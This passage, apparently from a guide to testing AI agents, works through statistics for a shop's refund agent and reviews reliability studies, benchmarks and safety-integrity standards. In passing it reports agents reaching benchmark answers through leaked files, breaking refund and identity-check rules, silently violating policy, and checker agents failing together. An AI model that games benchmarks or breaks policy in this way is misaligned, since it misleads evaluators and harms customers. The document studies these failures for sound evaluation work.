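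After fixing the two faults, the shop needs to test on fresh requests, partly because a repair can introduce new faults. If it reran the same 300 tests, a clean result would mainly show that the fixes worked on the two requests that had failed.

A good agent can also fail a short test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 300 tests. The shop would do better to plan a longer test and decide in advance how many errors it will accept.

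### When the limit is too optimistic

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose an employee writes 10 template requests and produces 30 variations of each by changing names and dates. If the agent's success depends entirely on the template, the shop has run only 10 independent tests. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%, not the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

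Usually the dependence is partial. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 tests provide about as much information as 77 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3.9%.

Failures can also cluster in live use, for example when a database change makes the agent refuse every request for an afternoon. When Pan and colleagues allowed for clustering in driverless-car records, the uncertainty about one company's trend grew by roughly 40%, and they could no longer distinguish its apparent improvement from no change.

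The other assumption is that the test requests resemble the real ones. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of domestic requests wrong and 6% of those in foreign currencies. If 5% of the test requests are foreign, its error rate in the test will be about 0.5%. If 20% of the real requests are foreign, the same agent's live error rate will be about 1.4%, which is over the limit. Running more tests with the same mixture would make the shop more confident in the 0.5% figure without bringing it any closer to the live rate.

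Even with the right mixture of cases, testing can't put an upper limit on how often dishonest customers will get undeserved refunds, since they can reuse any wording that works.

Even a good result applies only to the version the shop tested. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that changing a model's training can introduce errors in areas that seem unrelated to the change. After updating conventional software, engineers can often retest only the parts the change affects, but Adelard expects a retrained model to need much more retesting.

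### Testing for severe errors

To show that severe errors occur less than once in 25,000 requests, the shop needs about 75,000 tests without one, which is seven and a half months of its traffic. If it tested on live requests and the agent's severe error rate was right at that limit, it should expect three severe errors, costing $150,000 in total.

Replaying old requests is safer and much faster, but somebody has to decide whether each result is right. At three minutes per request, 75,000 requests would take 3,750 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Software could do part of this by flagging every payment over a certain size, but it would be worse at noticing a reply that gives away something private. Old requests also can't show how a real customer would react if the agent asked an odd question.

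Researchers are looking for ways to measure rare failures with fewer tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies a model that occasionally writes insecure code, specifically a comparison whose running time can leak information. The failure usually didn't appear in 2,000 runs per model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether extra training on secure code had made it rarer. Their method reverses the effect of that training until failures become common, measures how often they occur, and calculates the normal model's failure rate from the result. The estimate depends on that calculation being right, and it covers only one specified failure on one given prompt, so the shop would have to repeat the process for every kind of severe error and many kinds of request.

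An older technique, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on the risks of agents working through long sequences of steps, describes it as multiplying the probability of each stage given the one before. For example, the agent might pay out $50,000 only if it misreads the amount and then skips a confirmation step. If it misreads one amount in 200, and skips the confirmation after one misreading in 200, it makes the payout once in 40,000 requests. The shop could check each figure with about 600 tests without a failure, planting wrong amounts to test the confirmation step. But the method covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of.

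The shop might try the same multiplication with a second agent that checks the first. If each makes a severe mistake on one request in 200, and their mistakes are independent, both would do so on only one request in 40,000. But their mistakes probably aren't independent, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. If the second agent misses half of the first one's severe mistakes, the combined rate is one in 400.

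### Preventing severe errors by design

The agent never needs to make large payments, so the shop can block them instead of running enough tests to show that they're rare. Suppose the payment system, which is ordinary software outside the agent's control, rejects any refund above $500. However many times the agent tries to pay $50,000, the money won't leave the account.

Adelard describes this approach for nuclear plants, where conventional software can cap an AI component's output so that every possible output is tolerable. Nobody then has to estimate how often the uncapped output would be dangerous. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) makes a similar case for agents that use software tools. In its tests, an agent could break a company's policy without any error message, so an operator wouldn't know which runs to repeat. A fixed check blocks a known forbidden action on every run.

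If 3% of requests are for more than $500, the cap will require staff to handle 300 requests a month, and the shop will lose $1,200 in savings. That is much less than the $20,000 a month that severe errors would cost at the break-even rate.

A cap on single refunds isn't enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could pay $500 a hundred times. The shop also needs to allow only one refund per order and to limit the daily total. The cap doesn't protect payment details either, so the agent shouldn't be able to see full card numbers. The shop still has to test these controls, but a spending cap is simple code. A tester who tries $499, $500 and $501 has good reason to expect the cap to treat $50,000 the same way as $501.

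Severe errors that nobody has imagined remain possible. A cap also doesn't show that the agent is any good, since, as Adelard points out, a random number generator could be just as safe behind suitable limits. To learn about ordinary errors, the shop still needs its 300 tests without a failure, or a longer test that allows for some failures.

### How rare failure must be in aircraft and cars

Industries that can kill people have long set levels for the failures they will tolerate. Many call them safety integrity levels. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, collected the approximate hourly rates:

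| At most one failure in | Aircraft software | Cars | General industrial standard (IEC 61508) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion hours | A | | |
| 100 million hours | | D | 4 |
| 10 million hours | B | B, C | 3 |
| 1 million hours | | A | 2 |
| 100,000 hours | C | | 1 |
| 1,000 hours | D | | |

Level A is the strictest for aircraft but the least strict for cars, where D is the strictest. For cars, an airbag that inflates for no reason is a level D fault, and losing both rear lights is a level A fault. Engineers choose a car part's level by how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. A fault can therefore move to a stricter level when a car drives itself and nobody is ready to take over.

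Lohn used these levels in 2020 to argue that the most celebrated results in AI were far from what critical systems require. The best image classifiers of the time identified objects correctly somewhat less than 90% of the time. When allowed five guesses, their accuracy was in the high 90s. Either way, they failed more than once in a hundred uses. A classifier that looked at ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, which is only level D for aircraft. Lohn concluded that AI had a reliability problem even before anyone considered how to test it. Lohn also found that accuracy fell gradually rather than suddenly as pictures became less familiar.

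Those accuracy figures are out of date, but the conversion to hours still matters for any system that makes many decisions a second. It is also the weakest part of the argument, because it treats every misclassified image as a failure of the whole system. A car that misses a pedestrian in one frame has another chance to detect her a tenth of a second later. Lohn acknowledges that the levels apply to whole systems, and that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. But successive video frames are very similar, so a classifier that misses the pedestrian once may well miss her again.

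The refund agent's limit for severe errors looks modest on this scale. The shop receives about 14 requests an hour, so one severe error in 25,000 requests is one in about 1,800 hours. That is slightly stricter than level D for aircraft, and more than 500,000 times less strict than level A. Showing that the agent meets this limit still takes 75,000 tests without a severe error.

### The limits of testing

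In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test conventional flight software against a very strict limit on failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it will run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years.

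Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. By their calculation, an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it survives another 10,000 is about 9%. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours, the observer must either watch it run for a million hours without failure or have very good reasons, before the test, to believe it is reliable.

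A developer's record is one possible reason, but it adds limited support. If a company's method has produced 10 successful systems out of 10, the same kind of calculation gives its next system an 11 in 12 chance of success. That is far too low for an aircraft, even if we generously assume that the next system resembles the earlier ones.

Even so, the requirement itself is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of one failure in a billion hours still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

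Aviation and industrial standards get around the problem by prescribing stricter development practices at higher safety levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that there was still no agreement on what following those practices proves about the failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

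Faster computers have made it easier to run enough tests. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than they run in real use, and the refund agent is one of these. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that simulation had become inexpensive enough to allow much longer tests, and denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing could show. But they thought the doubt was now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the method of judging answers right or wrong can be trusted. The second doubt is serious for an AI agent, since the correct answer is often a matter of judgement.

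### Should the standard be human performance?

One objection to all these comparisons is that AI often replaces people, who fail far more often than aircraft software. A shop doesn't require a clerk to handle 75,000 requests without a severe mistake before hiring them. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk because human surgeons also fail. Lohn accepted that a one-in-a-million failure rate might be an unfair goal for image classifiers, which already did better than people on the standard test.

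The objection is right about the refund agent, and the cost formula should include the clerks' own errors, which it has so far left out. Suppose clerks make ordinary errors on 1% of requests and severe ones on one in 100,000. Their errors then cost an average of $2.50 per request, which the shop stops paying when the agent takes over. The agent's errors may therefore cost up to $6.50 per request instead of $4. If the agent's ordinary error rate is 1%, the limit for severe errors loosens from one in 25,000 to about one in 11,000. Showing that the agent meets this limit still takes about 33,000 tests without a severe error, so the argument for a cap still holds.

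The comparison is fair only if the shop measures its clerks on the same kinds of request and with the same definition of an error. Few businesses have such figures, so they can easily end up comparing the agent's measured error rate with a guess at the clerks' rate, which may be much too high or too low.

People are also less likely to all make the same error at once. If one clerk out of ten misunderstands a new returns policy, she gets her own requests wrong until a colleague notices. An AI agent that misunderstands the policy makes the same mistake on every request the policy affects. Lohn argues that variety among human operators helps protect against failures across a whole fleet, though it also makes testing all of them in depth impractical. He also says that critical systems have had a century to adapt to fallible people. A pilot has a co-pilot, checklists and a licence that the authorities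 can withdraw, and most AI systems don't yet have comparable safeguards.

Conventional software is another alternative to AI, besides people. Adelard would accept some risk from AI where it prevents larger risks, but also expects those who use AI to show that it is preferable to conventional technology. If 4,000 of the shop's monthly refund requests are for less than $20, a few lines of ordinary code could pay them automatically. The shop would lose some money on undeserved refunds, but it would need the agent for only the other 6,000 requests.

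## Testing with repeated runs and longer tasks

The calculations for the refund agent assumed that the shop runs each test request once. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, a single run can't show whether it always refuses that request or does so one time in ten. The shop can find out by running the request repeatedly in a copy of its payment system, where no real money moves.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

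Researchers summarize repeated runs with two measures that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for eight versions of a fix, run a test suite on each, and keep one that passes. It would overstate the refund agent's reliability, because that agent pays out on its first attempt. Pass^k is closer to what the shop's customers want, since eight people with the same claim should all get the right answer.

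A third measure, outcome consistency, depends only on whether the runs agree. For each task, the evaluator calculates (2p − 1)² from the success rate p. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's outcome consistency is the average of these values over all tasks.

Systems A and B both succeed on 90% of tasks, but these measures separate them:

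| | System A | System B | A system that always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% | 0% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

A system that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a consistency score means little without the success rate. Evaluators also have to calculate pass^k for each kind of task before averaging, because raising the overall 90% to the eighth power gives 43% for both systems, which is wrong for A.

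Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of simulated shop tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in every one of eight runs. That second figure would have been 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on the same tasks.

Repeating old requests doesn't replace testing new ones. The shop learns no more about System A's average success rate from five runs of one request than from a single run, because all five have the same result. With System B, it learns as much from those five runs as from five new requests. The shop doesn't know in advance which system its agent resembles, so it could run all 300 requests once and repeat perhaps 50 of them.

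### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using repeated runs and several other tests. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. The researchers presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policy, and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

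Their protocol calls for five runs of each task. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Runs still differed, because rounding and the load on a company's servers can affect a model's output. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with broken tools, and with changed data formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and they had GPT-4o read the records for broken rules. This gave twelve measures, all running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

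| Group | Measure | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | A score that falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with broken tools divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
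| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Wording | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 or 0) |
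| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

The announcement of an earlier version of the study, *New Paper*, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The formula behind those numbers mistakenly gave zero to every task whose runs disagreed at all, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. The researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, either in a file stored with the task or on websites that copy the benchmark, and they blocked these routes. In the current results, the agents' outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks,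 ranges from 0.55 to 0.87.

### What the repeated runs showed

The dashboard has a separate entry for each agent on each benchmark. Three of them, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, cover just over two years of progress:

| On τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
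|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled while outcome consistency barely changed. But Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mostly because it failed the same tasks every time, and that kind of consistency is not useful to an airline.

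The difference in consistency also depends on very few tasks. The accuracies in the table fit three runs per task better than the five in the protocol, since 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If each task was run three times, the scores imply that results varied between runs on five of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.5, six for GPT-5.2 and seven for Claude 3 Haiku. Using so few runs also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With three runs per task, System B would score about 0.76 on average instead of 0.64, because a task that fails one time in ten usually succeeds three times in a row.

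GAIA has more tasks than τ-bench and allows many more ways of solving each one. GPT-5.5 averages 0.61 on the consistency measures on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* entry for the model. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable overall than its predecessor. Google's models improved a little. According to Princeton's *Provider* entry for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5% of GAIA right with an outcome consistency of 0.73, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash got 79.2% right with an outcome consistency of 0.84.

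Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but they varied the order more. Averaged over both benchmarks, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Part of this gap comes from how the measures are defined, because two runs with the same mix can still differ in order, but any difference in mix also changes the order. A different order may be harmless, but it matters if the refund agent sometimes checks a purchase before paying the refund and sometimes afterwards.

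Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

### Rewording, broken tools and confidence

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools broke, but only two did so when GPT-4o reworded the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy on GAIA. The researchers find it odd that agents handle real technical failures better than casual phrasing.

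The broken-tool test was mild, which makes the difference less odd. The researchers' software interfered with 20% of the agents' tool calls, for example with a simulated timeout, but retried each affected call up to three times. The retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. All three would fail only about one time in ten, so an agent would have met a lasting fault on roughly one call in 50. The rewording test is weak in a different way, because a paraphrase can change how hard a task is. One GAIA question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names Paris.

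Calibration improved a lot, but some of the gain follows automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always reports complete certainty has a calibration score of 0.80 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.90 if it is right 90% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash seems close to this on τ-bench, with an accuracy of 80.8% and a calibration of 0.81. Its discrimination was 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from random confidence scores. On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Confidence scores like these would be little help to a manager who wanted to send the riskiest cases to staff.

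Newer agents break rules far less often. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The rules forbid making unauthorized changes, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks, and granting exceptions to customers who plead or threaten. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which should concern the shop. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's violations averaged a little above moderate on their scale, but only about five of its runs contained any.

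### How far the results go

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Averaged over both benchmarks, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These scales are hard to compare because even weak agents can score high on reliability. An agent that rarely succeeds still scores near the maximum for robustness if it keeps its few successes. The worst agent falls 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score and the best falls 0.13 short, less than half as much. The results on individual measures are more useful, particularly the weak discrimination on GAIA and the remaining sensitivity to wording.

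The study covers two benchmarks, and the researchers connected each model to its tools in only one way per benchmark. Connecting them differently might make the agents more consistent. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The safety scores also depend on GPT-4o, which can miss a violation or report one that didn't occur.

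The first section described the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. The researchers reply that this holds only at 100% accuracy. They compare the objection to saying that a perfect classifier is also perfectly fair, which is true but doesn't help anyone choose between imperfect classifiers. They expect models to keep falling short of 100% because benchmark designers keep making harder tests as models improve.

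If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% (System B's score) and 0.96 at 99%. So the objection is nearly right about consistency once accuracy is very high. The objection is also stronger for a fixed job than for a benchmark, because refund requests don't get harder when a better model comes out. But an agent that is right 99% of the time on clearly written requests may do much worse on badly typed ones, and its few errors may be expensive.

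### How errors accumulate

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. If a task needs n steps to go right, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the whole task succeeds with probability rⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, the same as its chance of completing all of 100 separate tasks at 99% each. An increase to 99.9% per step would look trivial in a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on the 100-step task to about 90%, more than doubling the number of finished tasks.

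The same formula gives the success rate each step needs. If a refund takes 10 steps and the shop wants 99% of refunds to be right, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied this reasoning to time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, however much it has already done. Its success rate then halves over a fixed length of task, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms over a fixed time. If the half-life is H, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

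P(t) = 2^(−t/H).

Setting P(t) to a required success rate p and solving for t gives

t = H × ln p / ln 0.5.

The task length t at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times H, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success, t is only 1/69 of H. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks would therefore succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes.

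### Comparing the half-life with METR's measurements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes figures that can be used to test the model. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people need, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of them.

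On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, so the agent was much less dependable on fairly short tasks than expected under that model.

One likely reason is that the tasks differ in more than length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours. A constant failure rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the actual one is about 40 minutes, because the agent often fails the first kind of task even when it is short. Ord's model would still fit each kind of task perfectly on its own.

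This matters when anyone converts a time horizon into an error rate. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes for a refund request. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Ord's formula predicts errors on 1.2% of five-minute tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of task length, and the curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons gives an error rate of about 8.5%. The shop loses money if the error rate exceeds 2%, so whether it bought the agent would depend on the choice of curve. METR measured other kinds of work, so neither number is evidence about refunds.

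METR's newer figures are much higher. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes on a revised set of tasks, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A half-life of 16 hours would give an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% horizons of the newest models are too uncertain to test Ord's ratio closely.

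### Two studies that disagree about the decline

METR's tasks vary in many ways at once. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to isolate the effect of the number of steps by using artificial tasks that can be made longer without otherwise changing. In one task, the agent tracks several account balances. In another, it applies a series of edits to a short piece of text. In a third, it follows a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each link and find the next. Nine models produced 10,664 usable runs.

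Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each model on each type of task. A geometric decline, in which the success rate shrinks by the same factor with every step, fit best in 28 of 36 cases. In the other eight, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed.

The hidden-chain results were the most dramatic, and a constant success rate per link fits them badly. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time on two-link chains, but none succeeded on more than a third of 16-link chains. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, completed every four-link chain and 87% of eight-link chains. At a constant rate it would have completed 76% of the 16-link chains, but it completed 13%. Each percentage appears to come from about 15 runs, so they are rough, but chance can't explain a fall that large. Mittal also projects success rates for well-known benchmarks, including 42% for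 eight-step tasks. These projections don't follow from the formula and are best ignored, because the average success rate per step was 61%, which gives about 2% over eight steps.

Khanal and colleagues measured a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and divided them into four groups by length, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed runs. Agents could earn partial credit. For example, one that found the cause of a slow database query but couldn't fix it earned a quarter of the marks.

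The average score in software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on the type of work as well as its length, and that it declines more than proportionally as tasks get harder. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single geometric curve for all work.

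Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. A person needs far longer to convert 1,000 files than one, but an agent can write one short program for either job. Document tasks may therefore get longer for people without adding many steps for the agent. Khanal and colleagues found in a pilot that human time and the number of steps can differ a great deal, so they recorded both.

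Partial credit can also hide a decline. An agent that completes eight of ten equally weighted parts of every long task scores 0.80, even though it never finishes a task. If the refund agent finds the right customer and order but refunds the wrong amount, it has still made an error, so the shop should count only the requests it completes correctly.

The studies agree that results on short tasks poorly predict results on long ones. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, some models moved several places in the rankings between medium and very long tasks. Both studies used mostly small or older models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents perform.

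### When multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

The formula rⁿ assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent can often notice and correct its mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but detects and corrects nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

An agent can recover only if something reveals the error in time to undo it. If the refund agent mistypes an order number and the database finds no match, the agent can try again, but if the number happens to belong to another order, nothing looks wrong. Coding agents have an advantage because broken code often fails a test. Ord noted that human success declined more slowly with task length than it would with a constant failure rate, and suggested that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

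Mittal's agents seldom recovered from a mistake. Their first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, and average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Some of this decline was inevitable, since a wrong edit to a piece of text spoils every later version of it. About 21% of runs also contained a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action. After the first mistake has ruined a task, later ones lower the average accuracy per step but not the success rate, so multiplying that average across all the steps underestimates the success rate.

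The same thing happens when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks go wrong at every step and the other 99% go perfectly. Its success rate per step is 99%, and it still completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are.

Khanal and colleagues looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. Their software flagged a meltdown when the variety of tools an agent used rose suddenly over a few steps. The most capable models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious plans. The method probably misses some meltdowns, since an agent stuck repeating one call uses fewer kinds of tools, and it may flag an agent that has a good reason to try several tools.

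The memory system that Khanal and colleagues tested to help agents remember what they had done didn't improve long-task scores for any of their ten models, and it lowered some. Mittal tried the opposite, shortening the history that the agent has to read, and success fell more steeply with the number of steps. Mittal takes this as evidence that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the text doesn't. But shortening the history may also have removed something the agent needed, so the experiment is better evidence against careless trimming than for Mittal's explanation.

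Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever a check is easy to run. For the refund agent, the best place for one is just before payment, where a few lines of ordinary code can compare the customer's name and the amount with the order. If they don't match, the agent can start again with little work lost, whereas after payment the shop would have to ask for the money back.

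## Testing under changed conditions and under attack

Repeated runs and longer tasks show how an agent copes with the kinds of request the shop already has in its sample. In use, it will also meet requests that were rare in the sample, customers who write differently, databases that break, and people who want money they aren't owed. The shop can test for these in roughly this order:

| Test | For the refund agent | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
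|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | A random sample of recent requests | The average error rate, while requests stay like the sample | Rare kinds of request |
| Subgroups | Extra samples of gift returns, foreign currencies and so on | An error rate for each group on the list | Groups that nobody listed |
| Natural changes | Requests from another season or country | How far performance falls under those changes | Other changes |
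| Faults | An order database that times out or returns a blank record | The agent's response to those faults | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Deliberate attack | Skilled testers trying to get undeserved refunds | That these testers failed in the time they had | Attackers with more time or better ideas |

The shop needs the results of the earlier tests to interpret the later ones. An error rate of 10% on requests from a new country means little until the shop knows the rate on ordinary requests. Testing under attack comes last because it takes skilled people, but the shop should still do it before release. If the results lead the shop to change the agent's instructions, it has to repeat all the tests, starting with the first.

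### How an average hides a weak group

An early version of the refund agent might get 98% of common requests right but only 40% of gift returns, where the person asking for the money isn't the person who paid. For most of the year, gift returns are 5% of requests. The average success rate is then

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 95%.

In January they rise to 30% of requests, and the average becomes

0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% ≈ 81%.

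The agent is the same in both months. Out of 10,000 requests, it makes 490 errors in an ordinary month and 1,940 in January.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest success rate among a stated list of groups. Here it is 40% all year, because it doesn't depend on how common each group is. It can change with the choice of groups, though. If the shop grouped its requests only by product, gift returns would be a small share of each product's requests, and every product might score about 95%.

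A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about 15 gift returns, too few for a good estimate. Chance also makes the worst-scoring of many groups look worse than it is. If 20 groups all have a true success rate of 95% and the shop tests each 20 times, there is nearly an 80% chance that at least one group will score 85% or less. The shop should therefore retest its worst-scoring group on fresh requests before spending money on it.

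The shop can get better figures by sampling rare groups on purpose, for example 200 gift returns and 300 other requests, and then weighting each group's result by its share of real traffic. This also lets it calculate January's average in October.

### Measuring a natural change

To measure the effect of a distribution shift, researchers run the same system on a familiar test and on one with different data. The new data can come from a fresh test set, another site or a later period. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this with more than 3,000 image models, including simple older methods as well as neural networks:

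| Change | Example | How well the old scores predicted the new ones (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| New test set | Photographs collected again by the procedure used for ImageNet, a standard test | 0.996 |
| Another site | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.88 for models first trained on other pictures, 0.54 for the rest |
| Later period | Satellite images from 2016–2018 instead of 2002–2013, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
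| Artificial change | Fog added to the pictures | 0.990 |

R² is 1 if the new scores lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against the old ones, and 0 if a line is no help in predicting them. (The researchers first stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, which made the lines straighter.)

Small differences in the new pictures lowered the models' accuracy substantially, even though people had closely repeated the original procedure. But a model that beat another on the old test usually beat it on the new one too, so a developer could use the old test to choose between models, though not to promise an error rate.

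This result and that of D'Amour and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, the standard scores of 50 copies of one classifier barely predicted how well they would do on altered pictures. Those standard scores typically differed by about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores differed widely. Similarly, height predicts weight well in a group of adults and children, but hardly at all among men who are all within a millimetre of 180 cm.

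One of the exceptions was a task to find tumours in slides of breast tissue, with the final test on slides from a hospital that hadn't supplied any training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Training on heavily altered copies of the slides reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

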